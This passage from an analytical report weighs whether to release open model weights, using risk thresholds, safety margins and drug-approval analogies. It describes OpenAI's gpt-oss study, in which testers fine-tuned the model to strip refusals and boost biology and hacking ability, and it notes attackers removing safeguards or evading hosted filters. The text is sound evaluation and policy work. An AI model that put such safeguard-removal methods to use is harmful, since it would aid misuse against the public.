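Publishing has other effects too. It benefits ordinary users and strengthens defenders, but it also enables opportunists and may cause losses that nobody can undo. Let G be the present value of these effects together, leaving out the sophisticated adversaries. Publishing is better when G is larger than the harm that withholding would prevent. Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives the reversal threshold:

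λ* = ρ × (H − G)/G

With H at $100 million and G at $30 million, the threshold is 0.35 × 70/30, or about 0.82 a year, which means an average wait of about 15 months. The developer should publish if the adversaries would need less time than that on average, and keep control if they would need more.

A threshold exists only if G lies between zero and H. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits, G is negative and withholding is better at every rate, even if the adversaries already have a perfect substitute. If G is $120 million, publishing is better even if they would never find one. In both cases, how quickly China or a criminal group could catch up does not affect which choice is better.

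The estimate also depends on the discount rate. At 10% a year, the rate in the earlier example of lasting misuse, an adversary rate of 0.95 means that withholding prevents about 10% of the present value of the harm instead of 27%. A year's delay avoids only a small part of a harm that lasts for decades. The delay may prevent much more harm if defenders use it to repair the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, but the simplified model leaves out lasting repairs. Commey treats an early start for selected defenders as a separate policy.

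### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers have measured the lag between open and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that a new open model matches, but they have not measured how long particular attackers take to find substitutes.

The most detailed figures on hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Testers gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

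The testers also let the models attack simulated company networks. One simulation had about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI used both kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and the testers made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability.

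Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lag in general ability averaged four months from January to May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of partly assembled furniture.

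Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. The WeirdML benchmark team's *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference could instead come from how the models were run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside companies to run open models, and those companies may not do it well.

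An average can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

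A developer that put these lags straight into Commey's formula would conclude that releasing almost any model adds very little. An average wait of four months is a rate of 3 a year, so after one year a release would add only 5% of the model's usefulness. A wait of seven months gives 18%, while Commey's illustrative rate for adversaries gives 39%.

The lags show how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know when the next adequate substitute will appear. If its model is the best open one, the lag behind closed models does not show this, because the next open model of the same quality might arrive in three weeks or in a year. When Z.ai was deciding whether to release GLM-5.2, the relevant comparison for an attacker who wanted to work offline was with other open models such as V4-Pro, and with whatever DeepSeek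 or Moonshot would publish next.

Some attackers also get access sooner than the lag suggests, because they can steal weights or get around a hosted model's safeguards without waiting for an open release. Others get it later, because they can't run the models they can download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it opened hosted access, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Commey notes that a national laboratory can meet that requirement but a small hospital can't. Most opportunists can't either, so they will have a usable substitute only if someone later produces a smaller version that they can run.

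A release can also add to the risk by making an existing ability cheaper, even if it adds no new ability. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets might find the cheap model more useful than a more capable one.

For these reasons, Commey leaves both rates open and lists them among the quantities nobody has measured. The published lags are still a useful check. Open models have recently caught up with the best closed models in months, so a developer that claims its model will stay unmatched for three years would have to explain why.

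### Many small steps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that it leaves out the total risk. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine alone, and that six developers, one after another, publish open models that each raise the share by 3 percentage points. A rule that allows each release to add up to 5 points over the best existing open model would approve all six. The share would then be 23%, although nobody had approved the combined increase of 18 points. A developer could even exploit the rule by publishing four models a year that add 3 points each instead of one that adds 12.

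*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that making open releases depend on comparison with earlier open releases is a slippery slope.

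Many companies allow such comparisons in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some way. Meta's critical threshold, for instance, covered a model only if a given catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft's framework assessed what a model adds to currently available open models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

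OpenAI's framework had a partial remedy. The company could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model with weaker ones, but it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom among hosted models, but they help much less with open weights, because users can remove the stronger safeguards.

The objection is not a reason to abandon marginal risk altogether. The total in the example grows because the rule permits 5 points each time, and a rule that permitted no increase would keep it at 5%. But testers can't reliably detect small increases. If 11 of 100 novices succeed with the old model and 14 of 100 with the new one, chance alone could easily explain the difference, and the developer might honestly report that it found no added risk. Six such reports would be consistent with a large total increase. Developers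 can address this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest open model, and by keeping a running total. If each release added 3 points and the limit were 10 points above the search-engine baseline, the fourth release would fail because the total increase would reach 12 points.

Another version of the objection concerns accidents. The post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a careless laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten such laboratories exist, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic is about 9.6%, and an eleventh raises it to about 10.5%. The eleventh adds almost as much risk as it would if it were alone, so the existence of the others does not excuse it. Marginal reasoning done properly leads to the same conclusion. One dangerous model can substitute for another when an attacker needs only one, but each additional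 model that might cause an accident makes an accident more likely.

Commey's rates include models that competitors are expected to release but have not published yet, and these are harder to account for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that when companies take expected releases into account, they may act recklessly partly because each expects the others to. Each of two developers could publish because it expects the other to, even if neither would have published otherwise. Commey's model takes the rates as given, so a developer can't use it to work out how its own decision would change what competitors do.

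### Absolute limits

An absolute limit judges a model by what it can do, whatever else is available. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for judging Chinese AI systems this way. It argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that looking only at who is ahead makes policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it narrows. The report is about assessing foreign systems, and it recommends, among other things, that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. It does not propose a limit on releases, but its reasoning also applies to a developer's own models, since a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous even if it trails the best model by a year.

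Attackers can't freely use the best closed models, so those models are a poor measure of what attackers already have. Standards that compare an open model with the closed frontier can therefore badly underestimate what its release adds. Tse and colleagues, for example, recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. If closed models improve quickly, an open model with a dangerous skill that no other open model has could fall into the lightest category. Distance from the frontier may still help indicate risk if defenders have used the best closed models to prepare, but the developer would need evidence that they have.

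The objection to absolute limits is that they can lead a developer to withhold a model without preventing any harm. Commey considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute, so that withholding leaves its ability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Suppose that publishing would prevent $15 million of damage a year through better defence, bring $10 million a year in other benefits, and enable $12 million a year of opportunistic misuse. The net gain is $13 million a year, which at a discount rate of 35% has a present value of about $37 million. If the irreversible losses are $30 million, publishing yields a net benefit of about $7 million, and withholding the model because it exceeded an absolute limit would be wrongful. If opportunistic misuse were $20 million a year instead, withholding would be right, even though it would not weaken the state adversary.

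The two standards are useful for different decisions. An absolute measure shows how dangerous the situation has become, which matters to a government deciding whether to strengthen defences or restrict all developers. Marginal risk shows what a single developer's own decision would change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for most dangers that existed before AI, but measuring it in absolute amounts rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

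The two standards conflict most sharply near the limit. In the six-model example, the fourth developer would break the 10-point limit by releasing its model, but withholding it prevents an increase of only 3 points. The share of novices who succeed stays at 14% if every developer keeps to the limit, but if a competitor publishes an equivalent model a month later, the share still reaches 17% and the developer has delayed the increase by one month.

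## Setting the threshold

After a developer has estimated how bad each error would be, counting only the harm its own release would add, it still has to decide how much risk of a wrongful release to accept. That depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a wrongful release would be twenty times as bad as a wrongful withholding, the developer should keep the weights private even when the release is probably harmless.

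### The formula

Let p be the probability that the release is dangerous, C_FN the cost of a wrongful release and C_FP the cost of a wrongful withholding. Publishing is an error only if the release is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Withholding is an error only if the release is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The developer should withhold when publishing has the higher expected cost:

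p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore:

withhold if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. It equals 1 ÷ (1 + L), where L is the loss ratio, C_FN ÷ C_FP. So a developer that can't put a dollar figure on either cost can still use the rule if it can roughly estimate how many times worse one error is than the other.

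| Loss ratio | Withhold if the probability of danger is above | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,001 |

The rule applies to any choice between accepting and rejecting something of uncertain quality. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives it for manufacturers that approve a production process after measuring a few dozen parts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI models and states it in odds, meaning the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not. A developer should deploy only if the odds of danger are at most 1 ÷ L. At a loss ratio of 20, the maximum odds are 1 to 20, which is the 4.8% probability in the table.

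### The running example

Suppose a developer estimates that a wrongful release would cost 100 and a wrongful withholding would cost 5. The unit could be $1 million or $1 billion without changing the answer. Based on comparable models, the developer estimates a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous.

The threshold is 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. Publishing has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and withholding has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. Without further evidence, the developer should withhold the weights, although there is a 90% chance that this will turn out to be a mistake.

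The inputs are rough, so it helps to double and halve each of them:

| Change | Threshold | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 10 | 4.5 |
| C_FN of 200 | 2.4% | 20 | 4.5 |
| C_FN of 50 | 9.1% | 5 | 4.5 |
| C_FP of 10 | 9.1% | 10 | 9 |
| C_FP of 2.5 | 2.4% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Prior of 20% | 4.8% | 20 | 4 |
| Prior of 5% | 4.8% | 5 | 4.75 |

Withholding has the lower expected cost in every row, but only slightly when C_FN is 50, when C_FP is 10 or when the prior is 5%. Making any two of these changes together reverses the decision. For example, with a C_FN of 50 and a prior of 5%, the expected cost is 2.5 for publishing and 4.75 for withholding. Few developers could claim to know both costs and the prior to within a factor of two, so a result this close should count as undecided.

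Multiplying the loss ratio by the odds of danger shows how close a decision is. The developer should withhold the weights if the product is above 1. Here the odds are 1 to 9, so the product is 20 × 1/9, or about 2.2. A clean test result would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 2.2 for publishing to have the lower expected loss.

Kaur uses the same product to work out how much testing a given loss ratio requires. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. If testers suspect that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous prompts, and the alternative is 0.5%, they need 915 prompts in a row without a harmful answer. If the suspected rate is 0.01% and the alternative is 0.005%, they need 92,097. A developer that fears a rare harm and assigns it a large loss may find that no affordable set of prompts would justify a release.

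### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory procedure, but nobody can directly measure the probability of harm. Testers therefore need to know which test result should stop a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, explains how to get from an acceptable probability of harm to such a result. It starts with a *risk threshold*, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers stricter treatment, whatever the resulting probability of harm.

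The conversion has three steps. The developer first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from the AI model's abilities to the harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

Suppose a developer decides that its release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The developer assumes that one novice a year seriously attempts the necessary laboratory procedure, and that 1% of those who complete it carry out such an attack. With a search engine alone, 5% of novices complete the procedure. If the AI model raised that share to 15%, there would be 0.1 more completions a year and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 more attacks, which is the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a success rate of 15%, and testers can check whether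 the model reaches it by giving the model to novices and counting how many complete the procedure.

If ten novices a year made the attempt, the capability threshold would be 6%, only one percentage point above the search-engine baseline, a difference too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The threshold that testers receive depends on a guess about how many attackers there are, so it is less precise than it looks. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because companies can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks.

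They also expect some companies to lower their risk estimates to get the answer they want. They suggest giving each step to a separate assessor, so that one person estimates how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another estimates how much it helps with releasing it. Fixing the threshold in advance guards against companies looking at the estimated risk and then deciding that it is acceptable.

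Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to state which harms it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total. The release threshold also applies to the total risk. If a developer allowed a 4.8% chance of danger from each of biology, hacking and loss of control, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. The period the threshold covers matters too, because a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and a limit on harm in the first twelve months would not count that harm.

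Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Most of the regulators whose limits Koessler and her co-authors reviewed seem to have copied them from elsewhere, and few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators did weigh benefits, but they borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, where they had measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of the benefit of open weights, because a developer may earn nothing from a download. The release formula avoids this problem by including lost benefits in C_FP, no matter who would have received them.

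### The safety margin

Suppose 6 of 60 novices complete the procedure with the model's help. The best estimate of the success rate is 10%, five percentage points below the capability threshold of 15%. Another 60 novices might have produced a rate of 6% or 14%. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is about 3.9 percentage points. If the developer treats its uncertainty about the true rate as a normal distribution centred on 10%, there is about a one in ten chance that the true rate is above 15%.

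If the release is dangerous whenever the true rate is above 15%, and the costs are those of the running example, publishing has an expected cost of 10 and withholding has one of 4.5, so the developer should withhold. If it had compared only its best estimate with the 15% limit, it would have published, even though the probability of danger is about twice the level at which the two expected costs are equal.

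The *safety margin* is the distance that the developer requires between its estimate and the limit, to allow for error in the estimate. For factory processes, Jiang and Yang derive a margin whose size in standard errors depends only on the loss ratio. The margin is zero at a loss ratio of 1, 1.67 standard errors at 20, 2.33 at 100 and 3.09 at 1,000. The estimate has to exceed the limit by the margin in a factory, where a high score is good, but has to be below the limit by the margin for a dangerous capability. With 60 novices and a loss ratio of 20, the standard error is 3.9 points and the margin is 1.67 × 3.9, or 6.5 points, so the developer could publish only if the measured rate were 8.5% or lower.

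A larger trial reduces the margin. If 12 of 120 novices had succeeded, the measured rate would still be 10%, but the standard error would be 2.7 points and the margin 4.6 points. The developer could then publish at any measured rate up to 10.4%. In general, quadrupling the number of novices halves the margin. Without a margin, a larger trial would not protect against mistakes in borderline cases. Jiang and Yang point out that a process whose true quality lies exactly on the limit has about a 50% chance of passing, however many parts the manufacturer measures.

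This calculation accounts only for chance variation in which novices took part. The developer also has to use judgement to widen the distribution, to allow for attackers who get more out of the model than the testers did. A larger trial doesn't shrink that part of the margin.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. In the release formula, both properties already raise C_FN, which raises the loss ratio and therefore the margin, so a developer that adds an extra margin for irreversibility counts it twice. A developer may still want to treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator does this by cutting the accepted probability by a factor of 100 each time the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. A developer can do it by giving large disasters more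 weight when it estimates C_FN.

### The precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators weigh the same two errors with much better data. A clinical trial normally has to keep the chance of approving an ineffective drug below 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note that medicine took such conventional figures from other industries, especially manufacturing, and ask what the limit would be if regulators based it on the harm each error does. As often in drug regulation, a false positive in their paper means approving an ineffective drug, which corresponds to wrongly releasing a model's weights.

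Their cost of rejecting an effective drug depends on how severe the disease is. They add the deaths from the disease to the years that patients lived with disability, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. On this scale pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The cost of approving an ineffective drug with side effects is 0.07 per patient for every disease, which they take from the same US health statistics. They then look for the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected cost, and get results like these:

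| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives optimal false-positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The rates differ so much because a patient who will otherwise die soon loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work. Under the release formula, approving a pancreatic cancer drug has the lower expected loss until the probability that it is ineffective exceeds 0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. The same calculation gives 42% for prostate cancer.

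*A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the American free-market organisation FEE, praised the working paper and called the regulator far too conservative. That criticism fits 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined, but the usual 2.5% error rate is too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. By the same reasoning, one fixed error rate for all AI models would be too strict for a model whose worst likely misuse is petty fraud and too lenient for one that might help start a pandemic.

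The analogy has limits, partly because nobody has figures on the misuse of open weights comparable to national statistics on pancreatic cancer cases and deaths. Nor does anyone know what share of dangerous AI models a given test would miss, whereas a clinical trial's error rates follow from its size and design. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume an even chance that a new drug works. When they raise that chance to 60%, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer goes from 27.9% to 51.2%. A developer's prior for its own model rests on less evidence than a regulator's prior for a drug, so the developer's result is even less reliable.

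A drug regulator can also set a different limit for each disease and withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful, whereas a developer publishes model weights for every use at once and can't withdraw them. Side effects fall on patients who agreed to take the drug and might have benefited from it, but most victims of a misused model will have had no say in its release.

### When nobody can defend a single probability

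In the running example, everyone accepts a prior of 10%. Suppose instead that the reviewers' estimates range from 1% to 20%, and nobody can show that any estimate is unreasonable. At 1%, the expected loss is 1 from publishing and 4.95 from withholding, so the developer should publish. At 20%, the expected loss is 20 from publishing and 4 from withholding, so the developer should withhold.

The reviewers could first try to narrow the range. Draft guidance from the US drug regulator on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier knowledge with new results, treats the prior as information from before the study instead of a subjective belief. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), by a statistician who had written about the guidance for the medical journal JAMA, endorses this framing. Reviewers who followed it would have to name the earlier models and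 incidents they used to choose their figures. That may expose figures that have no evidence to support them, but two people can still interpret the same limited evidence differently.

The *minimax regret* rule lets the developer decide without settling on one probability. The regret of a choice is its expected loss minus that of the better choice, so it depends on the true probability. The developer works out the largest regret each choice could bring and picks the choice with the smaller maximum. Publishing has its largest regret, 20 − 4 = 16, if the true probability is 20%. Withholding has its largest regret, 4.95 − 1 = 3.95, if the true probability is 1%. Under this rule, the developer should therefore withhold.

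With a range of 1% to 6%, the largest regret from publishing is 6 − 4.7 = 1.3, and the developer should publish even though some estimates are above the threshold. With only two choices, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the release threshold. The midpoints here are 10.5% and 3.5%, and the threshold is 4.8%. If the reviewers can't exclude any probability, the midpoint is 50%, so the developer should withhold whenever a wrongful release is the worse error.

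A *precautionary rule* gives priority to avoiding the worse error. In a moderate form, it allows publication only if even the highest credible probability is below the threshold. The three rules compare as follows, with the costs of the running example:

| Credible probability of danger | Expected cost | Minimax regret | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
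| 1% to 20% | Depends on the reviewer | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1% to 6% | Depends on the reviewer | Publish | Withhold |
| 1% to 4% | Publish | Publish | Publish |

Minimax regret and the precautionary rule differ only for the range of 1% to 6%. For that range, a developer that follows the precautionary rule risks a regret of 3.95 to avoid one of at most 1.3. This is hard to justify if the cost estimates are right, but it makes more sense if the developer suspects it has underestimated C_FN.

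Both rules depend only on the lowest and highest estimates. If nine reviewers give estimates between 1% and 6% and a tenth gives 40%, the midpoint rises to 20.5% and the minimax-regret choice changes from publishing to withholding. Somebody therefore has to decide which estimates are credible, and a developer that wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the reviewers. Averaging the estimates reduces the influence of a single outlier, but it assumes we know how much weight each reviewer's estimate deserves.

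### Imagined catastrophes

A stricter precautionary rule has no threshold and forbids any release that could lead to severe and irreversible harm. Critics object that anyone can then block any release by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The expected-cost rule has a similar weakness. If someone persuades the developer in the running example that C_FN is 5 million instead of 100, the threshold drops to about one in a million. Testing could hardly establish a probability that low. Kaur calculates that if a harmful answer is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds of danger.

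One reply is that a catastrophe should be weighted by its probability. C_FN averages over everything that could follow a wrongful release, so a scenario a thousand times worse than another but a million times less likely adds much less to it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler et al. found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. They warned that this can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may never get the model or society may strengthen its defences. Whoever proposes a scenario should therefore write down its steps and estimate the probability of each.

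This removes scenarios that are merely imaginable, but a small probability of catastrophe can still determine whether to release the weights. In the earlier set of 1,000 wrongful releases, one catastrophe raised the average loss to about $5.1 billion. If a wrongful withholding costs $80 million, the threshold is about 1.5%. If the catastrophe follows only one wrongful release in 100,000, the average loss is about $145 million and the threshold is 36%. With a prior of 10%, the developer should withhold in the first case and publish in the second. It can at least calculate the threshold both ways and disclose that its decision depends on a guess about the probability of catastrophe.

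Another reply is that people can also imagine catastrophes from withholding the weights. Withholding might help a few companies gain lasting control over AI, or keep outside researchers from finding a flaw that later proves fatal. If the developer adds 10,000 to both costs in the running example, the threshold rises from 4.8% to almost 50%, and publishing becomes the better choice. That threshold is no more trustworthy than one in a million, because the number behind it is equally unsupported. The developer needs to apply the same standard of evidence to both costs.

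The strict rule also fails because it forbids the alternatives to release. Attackers could steal the weights of a hosted model, or even of one that the company keeps entirely to itself, so either option might end in catastrophe. To choose among release, hosting and internal use, the developer has to compare how likely catastrophe is under each, which the strict rule doesn't allow.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set very low limits on risk but don't require it to be zero. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In industries that use two limits like these, operators whose risk falls between them typically have to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nuclear regulators have far more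 experience of failures than AI developers do, so it is safer for developers to adopt the two-limit structure than the specific numbers.

These replies don't help a developer whose own risk model supports a serious chance of catastrophe. If the developer can defend the estimate that one in 1,000 wrongful releases leads to catastrophe, then 1.5% is the right threshold. At that threshold, a model with a 10% prior probability of being dangerous needs evidence that cuts its odds of danger by a factor of about seven before the developer can release it.

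## Testing the model as an attacker would use it

A developer that wants to lower the odds of danger has to get most of its evidence from tests of the model's capabilities. The value of a clean result depends on which version the testers used and how hard they tried to make it do something dangerous.

### The version that attackers would use

A company that hosts a model can test it together with its filters and monitoring, because users can't access the model without them. For someone who downloads the weights, the only safeguard is the model's own refusals, which they can remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an attacker can also train the model to be better at a harmful task, so the attacker's version may be both more compliant and more capable than the published one.

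OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that testing only the published version of a model can be misleading. The published version scored zero on a set of questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further on biology scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%. A model with no ability in this area would also have scored zero, so OpenAI could not have detected this ability by testing only the published version.

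In *malicious fine-tuning*, the developer's testers train the model further, as a capable attacker might, and then measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step before an open release. Sending a model questions and grading the answers gives only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Fine-tuning raises that bound, but it still doesn't give an upper limit, because attackers could also merge the model with another or edit its weights directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for open weights, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

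### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger of its two gpt-oss models before publishing the weights in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, expert data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

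The study tested whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level that OpenAI's safety framework labels "High". In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The study also measured how much gpt-oss would add to what existing open models could already do. It covered biology and hacking but left out the framework's other category, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and further training was unlikely to change that.

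For comparison, they used three open models in biology (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3 in both fields. The o3 version in the biology tests did not refuse requests, so it represented what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards.

OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and another that it had also trained further on biology with web browsing. The second version produced these results:

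| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
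| Explaining failures in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 80th percentile of 12 biologists | Worse | Clearly better |

For TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not online, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Compared with experts, gpt-oss did worst at working out what had gone wrong in a procedure, and it stayed below expert level even after training aimed at this skill. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

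The comparison with the open models was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others. Some of the fine-tuned model's apparent lead would probably disappear if an attacker put the same effort into fine-tuning Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the published version of gpt-oss, tested without browsing.

The timing of competitors' releases also affected this finding. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI concluded that with both available, gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same scores might have supported a different conclusion about what the release added a few weeks earlier.

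### The hacking tests

For hacking, the testers used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final measurement. The training seemed to raise the score on these slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

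The testers also placed the models in five small simulated networks, four of them easy, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them without hints, although the testers expected a security professional could complete all five.

Fine-tuning helped less on hacking tasks than in biology, where most of the gain came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security.

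More attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system might alert the defenders.

These results are out of date. In AISI's July 2026 tests, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far through a 32-step simulated network as a leading closed model from late 2025. The networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a developer could not cite the zero scores from 2025 as evidence about an open model today.

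### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. The biology conclusion depended partly on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High and which still outscored fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. They also call the results noisy and warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level.

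Three outside reviewers examined the method before the release: SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance and added training data closer to that test.

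METR (2025) published its own account of the review. The review was narrow, since reviewers could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

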